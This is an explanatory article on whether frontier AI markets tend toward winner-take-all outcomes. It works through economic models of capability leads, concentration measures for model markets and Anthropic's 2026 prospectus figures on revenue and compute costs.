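# Winner-take-all competition in AI and the value of a capability lead

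## What a capability lead is and why being first might pay

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Elon Musk's xAI. They sell access by subscription or by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. Developers incur most of the cost of a new model before any customer pays for it, and whether they recover the money depends partly on how good their rivals' models are. This is why there is interest in the capability lead, which is how far one developer is ahead of the next.

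In a winner-take-all market, the first-ranked firm gets nearly all the profit, even if it is only slightly better. If frontier AI is such a market, a lead of a few weeks could be worth an enormous sum, and a company that spends those weeks on safety testing gives up a lot of money. If it isn't, releasing sooner is worth much less. Either way, the sums are large. In November 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*, Anthropic was aiming for a market value of $1.5 trillion in its public offering, and private investors had recently valued OpenAI at $1.3 trillion.

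### Months ahead and performance ahead

A capability lead can be measured in months, as the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level, or in performance, as the gap between their scores on the same test on the same day. How many points a lead of one month represents depends on the pace of progress, which changes. Suppose the best score on a test rises by one point a month and the follower is three months, or three points, behind. If the whole field doubles its pace, a three-month lead becomes six points. If progress stalls instead, the follower might stay three points behind for years.

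Scores also understate the differences between models near the maximum score. A model that gets 98% right scores only one point higher than one that gets 97%, but it makes a third fewer errors.

Neither measure shows how much a model is worth commercially. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that making a chatbot smarter "doesn't really help the average consumer that much", whereas one good suggestion about a drug molecule could be worth tens of millions of dollars to a pharmaceutical company. He also thinks Claude, GPT and Gemini are good at different things, even different types of coding. If so, a developer can lead at some tasks and trail at others, which a single ranking would hide.

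### Four ways the market could settle

| Outcome | What sustains it | What a lead earns |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | Buyers agree on the best product and one firm can serve them all, or a lead in customers reinforces itself | Nearly all the industry's profit |
| A few large firms with different products | High entry costs and buyers with different needs | Higher prices in the uses where the developer leads |
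| Natural oligopoly of similar products | High entry costs | A larger share and a somewhat better margin |
| Commodity | Many suppliers with interchangeable products | Very little, and briefly |

A market can become winner-take-all because of costs or because of customers. On the cost side, the extreme case is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more can. On the customer side, the market can tip, meaning that one firm's lead in customers starts to reinforce itself until rivals fade. Tipping can come from a network effect, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it or build for it. It can also come from data feedback, in which use of a product yields data that improve it, which attracts more use. Switching costs, meaning what a customer loses in money, time or quality by changing supplier, then hold customers in place.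 Multi-homing, the use of several competing suppliers at once, weakens these customer-side effects.

A natural oligopoly is a market whose costs leave room for only a few firms, however large the market grows. The profit from a lead in such a market depends on how the firms compete. Amodei's argument to Patel rests on the textbook Cournot model, in which each firm decides how much to produce and the price adjusts until everything sells. Suppose the most any buyer would pay is $10, each $1 cut in price adds a million sales, and each sale costs the seller $2. A monopolist would charge $6. With three equal firms, the price would be $4 and each firm would make a profit of $4 million.

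If buyers value one firm's product at a dollar more, its profit rises to about $7.6 million and each rival's falls to about $3.1 million. The leader then earns 55% of the industry's profit, which is a good reason to lead but far from winner-take-all.

In the Bertrand model, the firms set prices instead, and each can serve every customer who comes. With the same figures, the two laggards undercut each other down to $2, and the leader charges just under $3 and takes every customer. It makes about $8 million, only slightly more than in the Cournot model, but the others make nothing. Being first rather than second is therefore worth $4.5 million in the Cournot model and $8 million in the Bertrand model, although the leader's product is better by the same amount in both. The Cournot model suits industries that must build capacity before they can sell. A shortage of AI chips moves the market closer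 to that model, while spare capacity moves it closer to Bertrand.

A commodity market needs more suppliers. Some developers enable more companies to supply AI by releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A follower can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This can close part of the gap with the leader without repeating its research.

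Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, describes four futures that differ in how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one. "Brent Crude AI" is the oligopoly of similar products, and "Generic AI" is the commodity market. In "Big AI", models stay distinct and capital requirements stay high. He thinks this is the only future that justifies the valuations of the frontier laboratories. In "Specialized Frontiers", capital requirements are low and leads last, but only in particular domains. Sellers of chips and computing power do well in all four.

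Market shares alone aren't enough to distinguish these outcomes. The usual summary, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), is the sum of the squared market shares in percent. It ranges from near 0 with many small firms to 10,000 with a single firm. Four firms with equal shares have an HHI of 2,500 whether their products are distinct or identical, though the reward for leading would differ a good deal between the two cases.

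### The economics of superstars

The economist Sherwin Rosen gave the classic explanation of why a slightly better product can take nearly everything in his 1981 paper "The Economics of Superstars", which was about performers and other professionals. For an AI example, suppose two subscriptions each cost $20 a month and a million people want one. The first solves 909 out of 1,000 typical tasks and the second solves 900, so the first is 1% better. If nine in ten buyers care only about solved tasks, they all choose the first. It then collects $18 million a month, nine times the $2 million that the second collects.

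Rosen's argument, as the Minneapolis Fed explains it, has two conditions. First, technology must let very few sellers serve the entire market. The phonograph let Enrico Caruso sing to everybody, when previously the best singer most people ever heard was a local one. Second, lesser talent must be a poor substitute for greater talent. In Rosen's words, hearing a succession of mediocre singers "does not add up to a single outstanding performance".

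AI models meet the first condition only in part. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, but every answer it gives uses chips and electricity. In the stylized numbers Amodei gave Patel, a model that brings in $4 billion a year costs $1 billion to run. A leader that runs short of chips has to ration access or raise its price, and the excess demand goes to the second-best model.

The second condition looks even more doubtful. If a solved task is worth ten cents to a buyer, the nine extra tasks are worth 90 cents a month, so buyers who simply count solved tasks will prefer the weaker product once it costs less than $19.10. For work that a computer can check, such as code with a test suite, several cheap attempts may do as well as one expensive one. For a legal argument or a research plan that nobody can check quickly, Rosen's singers are probably the better comparison.

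Perri (2014) argues in *Substitution and superstars* that Rosen's model doesn't strictly require the second condition, imperfect substitutes, because more talented people produce more, which is enough to make total earnings rise steeply with talent. Imperfect substitution is needed to explain why pay per unit also rises steeply. For AI, this means that a leader might win most of the customers without being able to charge them much more.

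### Patent races and races without an end

In a patent race, only the first firm to finish wins the prize. The law bars the runner-up from selling the same invention, even if it developed the invention independently and finished only a day later. Contest sensitivity is how strongly the chance of winning a prize depends on arriving earlier than rivals. It is very high in a patent race, where a week can determine which of two closely matched firms wins.

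The market for models has no such rule. A company that matches the leader's model a month later is free to sell its own. *Neural Network Effects*, an Institute for New Economic Thinking article on work by the economist Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, reports that 14 companies had surpassed the original GPT-4 by October 2024, about a year and a half after its release. OpenAI itself had released seven updates in that time. With several developers on such a schedule, a new model comes out every few weeks, and each one could take the lead.

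*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, describes AI development as a perpetual R&D race, one with no definitive endpoint. Early movers in such a race can still gain by keeping methods secret, creating switching costs, and securing talent, data and hardware before these become scarce. Late movers also have advantages, because they free-ride on the front-runner's research and know more about what customers want and what regulators will allow. The paper concedes that a first-mover advantage in AI may not exist, in which case speed is worth less and there is less pressure to cut corners on safety.

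They also cite research in which perpetual races tend to end with the leader holding a monopoly, so competition may not last even without a finish line. The race could also have an endpoint if AI systems sped up AI research so much that a small lead grew until nobody could close it.

### Three quantities that make up the value of a lead

If there is no single prize, valuing a lead takes three estimates: the extra profit the leader makes while ahead, how long it stays ahead, and what remains after a rival overtakes it. Doubling the duration adds as much as doubling the monthly profit, and what remains can matter more than either, though public discussion tends to focus on the profit. For example, a lead that earns an extra $1 billion a month for two months, with no lasting benefit, is worth $2 billion. A lead that earns an extra $250 million a month for a year, and then leaves the company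 with loyal customers worth $100 million a month for two more years, is worth $5.4 billion before discounting.

On duration, Patel suggested to Amodei that a laboratory which stopped training new models would "make profit for two months" and then lose its margins. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) is less pessimistic. It gives benchmark leads a half-life of six to twelve months and says that switching costs do not decay in the same way, because customers have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into their software pipelines and compliance procedures. This claim about the third quantity is open to doubt, since Mint reports that many of the heaviest users of such agents have begun to move to cheaper models.

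OpenAI's last two years show why the business left to a company that loses the lead matters. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $13 billion, nearly triple Anthropic's. Mint reports that for 2026, Goldman Sachs expected revenue of $53 billion for Anthropic, and OpenAI expected $35 billion for itself. Goldman was the lead bank on Anthropic's offering, and Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI deducts the partners' share. By these forecasts, OpenAI lost first place in about a year, but its revenue still nearly tripled.

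Revenue is often reported as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. This can differ greatly from the revenue earned over a year. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue in 2026 as $16.8 billion. Multiplying that by four gives a run rate of about $67 billion, well above the $53 billion Goldman expected for the calendar year.

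A developer that loses its lead still owes the money for any data centres it ordered to support that lead. Amodei told Patel that even a slight miscalculation in such spending could sink his company (Fortune, 2026).

### What executives and economists expect

The argument that AI tends towards monopoly comes mainly from economists. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) finds that the costs of the business push towards natural monopoly, though it also allows for a small number of producers. The INET article of October 2024 describes Bertrand-like competition, with prices near the cost of serving customers, but still warns that data feedback, user inertia and AI systems that help build their successors could tip the market. Because this warning is about the future, counting today's rivals does little to refute it. *How an AI bust can make Big AI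 bigger* (Tom Wheeler, 2026) adds a cruder route to concentration, in which a financial crash lets the dominant firms absorb the rest.

Amodei told Patel, "I don't think this field's going to be a monopoly." He expects a stable group of "three, maybe four" firms, as in cloud computing. He argues that network effects produce monopolies like Facebook, while high entry costs produce small groups, because a newcomer must raise perhaps $100 billion and its arrival then lowers everyone's margins. He also expects models to stay more distinct from one another than cloud services are. Patel objected that the three leading firms were losing money, and that a leader's margin can never exceed its advantage over the next-best alternative, so the profits would depend on endless progress. Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI* partly answers the first objection by reporting that Anthropic made an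 operating profit in the first two quarters of 2026. The second objection still seems right to the extent that customers can substitute one model for another.

Amodei has an obvious interest here, since his investors need to believe in margins and, he joked, his lawyers never want him to say "monopoly". Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) also calls a winner-take-all outcome unlikely and says Anthropic's lead may be "fleeting". Its reason is that big institutional investors will hold shares in all the main companies, which has little bearing on who wins customers.

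Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has shifted his position. A chapter of his February 2025 interview with Patel was titled "AI won't be winner-take-all", and the next month he said that models "are getting commoditized". That November he told Patel, in *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, that a model company might suffer a "winner's curse", where it does all the hard work and is then "one copy away" from commoditisation. He made one exception, for a model better than all others by a "massive distance". By June 2026 he was warning of "a few models that eat everything they see", which The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of "a small number of AI systems"* read as a sign that commoditisation was happening more slowly than he had hoped.

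Javaid Sofi, writing in ProMarket, points out that cheap, interchangeable models would suit Microsoft because its cloud business earns money whichever model a customer picks. But Microsoft also held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, so its interests are mixed.

The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) fully accepts the commoditisation view in *A Change in AI Strategy*. He reports that prices fell 41% while token use rose 50%, that OpenAI cut the price of Luna by more than 80% to win market share, and that frontier models' share of tokens fell from 53% in August to the mid-40s. If the first two figures cover the same tokens and the same period, total spending fell by about 11%, as one would expect if buyers found the products interchangeable.

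Bloomberg Opinion cites a September 2026 survey of 200 companies by Enterprise Technology Research, in which open-weight models accounted for more than a third of enterprise token use, up from 23% a year earlier. Morningstar agrees with worried investors that capabilities are converging, prices are collapsing and switching is easy, but it still expects the leading laboratories to earn good returns through data feedback and lower costs. Token counts can't settle whether it is right, because open-weight tokens are cheap, and a third of the tokens may be a much smaller share of spending and an even smaller share of profit.

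## Measuring how concentrated the markets for AI models are

A company's market share depends on which sales an analyst includes and the unit used to count them, so analysts can reach different conclusions about who is winning. In late 2026, OpenAI has the most popular chatbot, but Anthropic has higher revenue. On one platform for software developers, open-weight models process more text than all closed models combined.

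### Which sales to include

*Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) compares four figures for 2025 that the trade press calls "the AI market". The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures counted $37 billion of American business spending on generative AI. Vendors' disclosed run rates added up to $100–135 billion worldwide. The research firm IDC put "AI Solutions" at $307 billion, and Gartner forecast $1.478 trillion for AI spending of every kind. Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion was 12% of the smallest total and 0.3% of the largest. The 12% overstates Anthropic's share of the American spending Menlo counted, because more than a third of Anthropic's sales were outside the United States.

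The markets where buyers choose between frontier models are the useful ones for judging what a lead is worth. Consumers choose a chatbot. Businesses pay by the token for access through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send text to a model. Programmers buy coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Concentration can also be measured using each developer's total revenue from its models.

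OpenAI leads among consumers. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 36.6% of American internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4% Google's Gemini and 5.4% Claude, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. That would give Claude 15% as many users as ChatGPT. In mid-2025 Claude had 2% of ChatGPT's traffic, by a Similarweb estimate in Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează* (2025). These two percentages can't be compared to measure Claude's growth relative to ChatGPT, because traffic counts visits and Emarketer counts people. Someone who opens Claude once a month counts as much in the forecast as someone who uses it all day.

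Menlo's 2026 *State of Enterprise AI* report estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of business spending on model APIs, compared with 31% for OpenAI and 9% for Google. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) explains that Menlo surveyed nearly 400 American decision-makers, who oversee more than $4 billion of AI spending, and combined their answers with its own estimate of the market. Menlo's report discloses that it is an investor in Anthropic.

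The same three companies receive 95% of API spending but only 69% of business spending on deploying AI more broadly. In coding tools, Claude Code and Codex accounted for $24 billion of the $34 billion total. Independent companies such as Cursor took most of the rest, but they buy models from the laboratories, so some of their revenue also appears in the API figures.

### Users, paying firms and money

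In November OpenAI told investors that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users. Advertising may eventually make the non-paying users valuable, but for now a company's share of users is a poor guide to its share of revenue.

Ramp, which handles card and invoice payments for businesses, tracks the percentage of its customers that pay each developer. *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (Econ Lab, 2026) reports the July 2026 figures as 42.4% for Anthropic and 39.5% for OpenAI. The gap is far smaller than Menlo's 55% to 31% because Ramp's index counts a company that spends $20 a month the same as one that spends $20 million. *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (The Decoder, 2026) also notes that Ramp's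 customers are mostly American. Since a business can pay both developers, these percentages aren't market shares and shouldn't be squared to calculate an HHI.

### Working out an HHI

Menlo's 2026 shares of API spending do add up to 100%, so they can go into the index:

- Anthropic: 55 × 55 = 3,025
- OpenAI: 31 × 31 = 961
- Google: 9 × 9 = 81

The sum is 4,067. The remaining 5% adds 25 points if it all belongs to one company and almost nothing if it belongs to many, so the HHI is between 4,067 and 4,092. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI shows that about two and a half equal-sized firms would produce the same figure. Under the merger guidelines that the American antitrust agencies issued in 2023, a market is highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800. The agencies use that threshold to help decide which mergers to examine, and exceeding it doesn't establish that anyone has monopoly power.

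The range is much wider for coding tools because the $24 billion figure combines Claude Code and Codex. The two contribute about 2,500 points if their sales are equal, and about 3,100 if one has three times the sales of the other.

The index also doesn't show which company leads. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in OpenAI, surveyed 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI had about 56% of their spending on models. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports that the executives expected OpenAI to have 53% in 2026, with 18% each for Anthropic and Google. These expected shares give an HHI of about 3,500, not far from the HHI for Menlo's figures, in which a different company leads.

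| What the figure counts | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US internet users, 2026 forecast | 36.6% | 5.4% | 27.4% | Emarketer, which sells research |
| Ramp customers that pay, July 2026 update | 39.5% | 42.4% | – | Ramp, which sells payment services |
| Large companies' model spending, expected for 2026 | 53% | 18% | 18% | a16z, an investor in OpenAI |
| US business spending on APIs, 2026 | 31% | 55% | 9% | Menlo, an investor in Anthropic |

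Each investor's survey found its own company ahead, which could suggest bias, but the surveys asked different people about different spending. The a16z respondents used OpenAI mostly for chatbots and customer support, and Anthropic for software development, which probably accounts for more API spending. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* supports its findings with Yipit data on about 1,000 companies, of which some 85% used OpenAI and 55% Anthropic. The data corroborate the findings on how many companies use each developer, but are little evidence of how much they spend. The forecast for 2026 now looks wrong in any case, since Anthropic's total revenue is well above OpenAI's.

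### Why one series falls and another rises

Menlo's earlier surveys allow the same calculation for past years. The shares for 2023 and late 2025 come from Menlo Ventures (2025), and those for mid-2025 come from Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025). The low end of each range assumes that the unnamed sellers are all tiny, and the high end assumes that they are a single company.

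| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Others | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50% | 12% | 7% | 31% | 2,690–3,650 |
| Mid-2025 | 25% | 32% | 20% | 23% | 2,130–2,300 |
| Late 2025 | 27% | 40% | 21% | 12% | 2,770–2,910 |
| Late 2026 | 31% | 55% | 9% | 5% | 4,070–4,090 |

Concentration fell as OpenAI lost its early lead, then nearly doubled as Anthropic built a new one. Some of the rise could come from a change in what Menlo measured, since it described its mid-2025 figures as shares of usage and its 2026 figures as shares of spending.

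*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds a steady decline instead. Its HHI falls from 4,558 in the first quarter of 2023 to 2,290 two years later and 2,086 in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI's share drops from 65% to 34%, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of cheap open-weight models, goes from zero to 13% within 18 months. Du now calls the market "moderately concentrated" using a threshold of 2,500 for high concentration, but it is still highly concentrated under the 2023 guidelines.

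It is unclear what Du's market shares measure. His three datasets cover prices, model characteristics and training costs, none of which yields a market share. DeepSeek's 13% share suggests that they measure use rather than revenue. In Du's price data, DeepSeek charged $0.14 per million input tokens when it entered the market in May 2024, while OpenAI charged $5 for GPT-4o. At those prices, DeepSeek would have to process about 36 input tokens to earn what OpenAI earned from one. Menlo, which surveys American businesses, put DeepSeek's share at 1% in mid-2025.

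Usage and spending can move in opposite directions when prices differ this much. Suppose one developer sells 40 million tokens at $10 per million and three others sell 20 million each at $1 per million. By tokens, the shares are 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, and the HHI is 2,800. By spending, the first developer's share is 87%, and the HHI is about 7,600. If the three cheaper sellers then double their volume, the token HHI falls to 2,500, while the spending HHI is still above 6,000.

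Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports a similar pattern on Vercel, a platform for software developers. Open-weight models processed 13% of Vercel's text traffic in April 2026 and more than half in August, yet Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. That share alone puts Vercel's HHI by spending above 4,000. Spending is a better measure of the value of a lead than traffic, though profit would be better still.

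Timing also explains part of the disagreement. Du's series and Menlo's surveys give similar figures for the first half of 2025, and Du's series ends in March 2026, before most of Anthropic's growth.

### Anthropic's prospectus

The best evidence on that growth is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it published before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, on 26 October 2026. A company is legally liable for false statements in a prospectus, so it is more reliable than a leak or a survey. But Anthropic chose which customer statistics to feature, and a prospectus gives one company's sales without the total sales needed to calculate its market share.

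*Anthropic IPO prospectus* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. According to the filing, Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and their share was falling. The Indian Express (2026) reports that the filing also attributes 5–7% of revenue over those months to customers whom Anthropic later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. These sales, worth roughly $2 billion, count towards Anthropic's market share, but it intends to stop making them.

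SEC rules require an auditor to check the annual accounts in an S-1, but allow unaudited interim results. The 2025 figure is therefore better verified than the quarterly figures for 2026, which are the basis for Anthropic's claim to first place.

The accounts in the first version of Anthropic's prospectus ended in June. thezvi argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company left out the third quarter because 26 days was too short to prepare full results to the required standard, not to hide it. An amendment on 2 November, described in Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), extended the accounts to September and put third-quarter revenue at $16.96 billion, slightly more than the $16.8 billion in earlier press reports.

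The amendment changed the picture of profitability more. Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter, after making its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The filings also conflict with Morningstar's report of operating profits in both of the first two quarters. They show an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year, so the first quarter's loss must have been about $1.7 billion.

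Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) noted that October's sales were still missing. Anthropic later disclosed a run rate of $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion in a month.

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most in any stock market debut. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) adds that a private sale of shares brought the total to $107.3 billion. The $1.5 trillion valuation includes stock options and restricted shares. Without them, it was about $1.1 trillion. The shares closed 17% higher on their first day, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

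In a Fortune commentary, *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, Pejic (2026) concludes that only Anthropic and Google are now in contention, because OpenAI lacks their access to capital. That access might matter a great deal for future models, but it isn't evidence about current market shares. In Menlo's survey, OpenAI gained API share over the past year while Google lost it.

### Putting two companies' revenue side by side

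Pejic gives third-quarter revenue of $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI. If both figures are accurate, Anthropic had 63% of the two companies' combined revenue. Jin reported the OpenAI figure in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, based on documents for OpenAI's investors that the Wall Street Journal saw. The newspaper's owner has a content-licensing deal with OpenAI.

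Gulf News warns in *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue figures "can't be compared directly". When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, includes that fee in its revenue and books it as an expense. Accountants call the question of whether to count the fee as revenue the principal-versus-agent question, and Futurum Group expected the SEC to look at it closely in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

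Deducting the fees kept by cloud providers gives a rough correction. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) calculates that the providers kept about 16 cents of each dollar of Anthropic sales they handled in 2025. They handled 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. If both proportions held in the third quarter, their fees came to $1.3 billion. The deduction may well have been larger, since Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that fees to all sales partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half, an increase equal to 17% of total revenue. At 17% of revenue, the third-quarter deduction would be $2.8 billion.

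Anthropic's comparable revenue was therefore around $14–16 billion, or around 60% of the combined total. It still led after adjusting for the difference in accounting, though by a smaller margin.

Reports of OpenAI's run rate also conflict. Gulf News mentions reports of both $50 billion and $70 billion for the end of September. The higher figure is hard to believe because it would mean $5.8 billion of sales in September alone, leaving about $2.1 billion each for July and August, less than OpenAI averaged a month in the spring. The Paypers, drawing on Reuters, gives $70 billion as OpenAI's projection for the end of 2026, which may be the source of the confusion.

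Google's share is harder to measure because it sells much of its AI inside its Workspace office software and its cloud contracts. Pejic points out that these sales don't appear as API spending, so Menlo's 9% is probably too low. If the hidden sales were worth $20 for every $100 that Menlo counted, Google's share would rise to 24%, Anthropic's would fall to 46%, and the HHI would drop from about 4,070 to about 3,350. Even Google may not have a true figure, since a customer that pays one price for email, storage and an AI assistant doesn't put a separate price on the assistant.

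### How quickly a snapshot dates

OpenAI's revenue grew by 18% in the second quarter of 2026 and by about 50% in the third, according to ANI's *OpenAI continues to report heavy losses as revenue rises*. Since its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, its first-quarter revenue must have been roughly $5.7 billion, still ahead of Anthropic's $4.7 billion. In the second quarter, Anthropic's revenue was about 70% higher than OpenAI's.

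Over the summer, the two companies grew at nearly the same rate, and Anthropic's share of their combined revenue stayed at about 63%. If the earlier trend had continued, Anthropic would have pulled further ahead.

Annual surveys show that business customers can switch providers quickly after a new release. Menlo's 2024 survey, which Willison (2024) quotes, found that OpenAI's share fell from 50% to 34% in a year while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 24%. Google's share tripled from 7% to 21% in the two years to late 2025, then fell to 9% over the next year.

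## Testing whether costs favour a few large developers

Business customers readily switch between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but little of their API spending goes to anyone else. The cost of building frontier models could explain why the leader changes more often than the group of contenders does. Whether the market can support one developer or several depends on how large that cost is, how often it recurs and how the developers compete.

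### The argument for natural monopoly

In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek note that a developer must pay for computing power, data, staff and energy before it has any customers. They cite an estimate of over $100 million for training GPT-4. Adapting a trained model to a particular use costs far less, and producing each answer costs very little. The training cost per sale therefore falls as sales grow.

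Average cost is F/Q + c, where F is the fixed cost, Q is the quantity sold and c is the cost of one more unit. Suppose a year of training and research costs $10 billion and serving a million tokens costs $2. A firm that sells five quadrillion tokens a year has a fixed cost of $2 per million tokens and an average cost of $4. If two equal firms split those sales, each must recover its own $10 billion from half as many tokens, and the average cost rises to $6. Because of this duplication, Vipra and Korinek consider a single producer the efficient arrangement in principle, though they warn that it would have substantial market power.

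Economies of scope strengthen the argument. The same model can plan a holiday and look for errors in code, so a developer that enters a second line of business doesn't have to pay F again, while a specialist does. The advantage is smaller where a use depends on private data. For example, a developer that wanted to provide healthcare itself would have to buy treatment records similar to those a hospital already has.

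The duplication matters less as the market grows. With ten times the sales, one firm's average cost is $2.20 and two firms' is $2.40. The market is still a natural monopoly by definition, but a second firm adds only 9% to costs, and competition could easily save buyers more than that. The argument therefore matters in practice only if F keeps rising. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate that spending on compute for frontier systems has roughly tripled every year. It concludes that the number of developers a market of a given size can support is falling fast. But the market is growing too, and the paper says it is unclear whether costs or the market will grow faster.

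### How many firms can cover their costs

Falling average cost means that a single firm could serve the market most cheaply, but it doesn't determine how many firms will survive. If the models are identical and every firm has spare capacity, price competition pushes the price down to the $2 it costs to serve a million tokens, and no firm recovers its $10 billion fixed cost. A second firm that foresees this will stay out, so price competition this intense leaves only one firm in the market.

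In late 2024, Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to this Bertrand case, yet new developers kept entering. They argue that entrants accept losses because they hope to be among the few that survive a shake-out like the one among digital platforms.

The Cournot model allows more firms. Suppose buyers spend a fixed total S each year, split equally among n identical firms. Each firm knows that selling more lowers the price of everything it already sells, and a firm with a larger share loses more from this. In equilibrium, each firm's margin as a fraction of the price equals its market share, 1/n. It keeps 1/n of its S/n in revenue, so it earns S/n² before fixed costs. New firms enter as long as this covers the fixed cost F, so entry stops near n = √(S/F).

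With S = $200 billion and F = $10 billion, the square root is about 4.5, so the market supports four firms:

| Number of firms | Each firm's profit before fixed cost | Each firm's profit after fixed cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $50 billion | $40 billion |
| 3 | $22.2 billion | $12.2 billion |
| 4 | $12.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 5 | $8 billion | –$2 billion |

Because of the square root, the market has to quadruple to support about twice as many firms, even if F stays the same.

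### Why a larger market may not bring more firms

In AI, F is unlikely to stay the same. The economist John Sutton explained why this matters in his 1991 book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*. Some entry costs, such as the price of a salt works, are exogenous, meaning that they are set by technology. Others are endogenous, because firms choose how much to spend on advertising or research to make buyers prefer their product. Sutton studied food and drink industries in six countries and found that larger markets could be much less concentrated when products were uniform, but that even the largest markets stayed concentrated when firms advertised heavily.

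Suppose S rises from $200 billion to $800 billion. If F stays at $10 billion, the formula gives eight firms. But a better product now wins buyers in a market four times the size, so one firm raises its research budget and the others have to match it or lose customers. If this continues until each spends $50 billion, S/F is 16 and the market supports four firms, as before, though their models are better.

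In a standard version of Sutton's model, with Cournot competition, the number of firms, n, solves (n – 1)²/n = b/2, where b is the percentage by which fixed cost must rise to make the product 1% better in buyers' eyes. Market size doesn't appear in the equation. There are four firms if b is 4.5 but only two if b is 1. With the lower b, improving quality costs less, so firms start raising their spending on it sooner.

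Research on scaling allows a rough guess at b for AI. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) assumes that quality rises with a model's size raised to a small power, and cites estimates of that power between 0.18 and 0.35. Training compute rises with the square of size if training data grow in proportion to size. Together these make b roughly 6 to 11, which gives between four and seven firms in Sutton's equation. This relies on the big assumption that buyers' willingness to pay is proportional to the paper's technical measure of quality, but it suggests that endogenous costs favour a small group of developers rather than one.

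Hao and Merrill study a monopolist deciding how large a model to train, where a better model can sell for more. In their model, more efficient chips lead the firm to spend more on training, as long as computing power limits it. In that case, more efficient chips wouldn't make it cheaper to enter the market. If the firm runs out of data instead, its training budget falls as chips improve.

Hao and Merrill also find that recent growth in training budgets is profitable only if buyers' willingness to pay rises almost in proportion to quality. Under their more cautious assumption, developers are spending too much. Sutton's escalation would also produce this overspending, because each rival spends partly to take customers from the others. Hao and Merrill do not include competition in their model.

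### What Anthropic's accounts show about costs

Anthropic's prospectus offers the best test of these premises. The serving and research figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which had to estimate the research figure. The percentages of revenue come from The Indian Express.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
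| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure as a share of revenue | 201% | 55% |

The premise that each use costs little is well supported. Anthropic spent 88 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers in the first half of 2025, and 15 cents a year later. The resulting 85% margin over serving costs also means that Anthropic wasn't by then in Bertrand competition, which pushes prices down to marginal cost, though it may have been in 2024.

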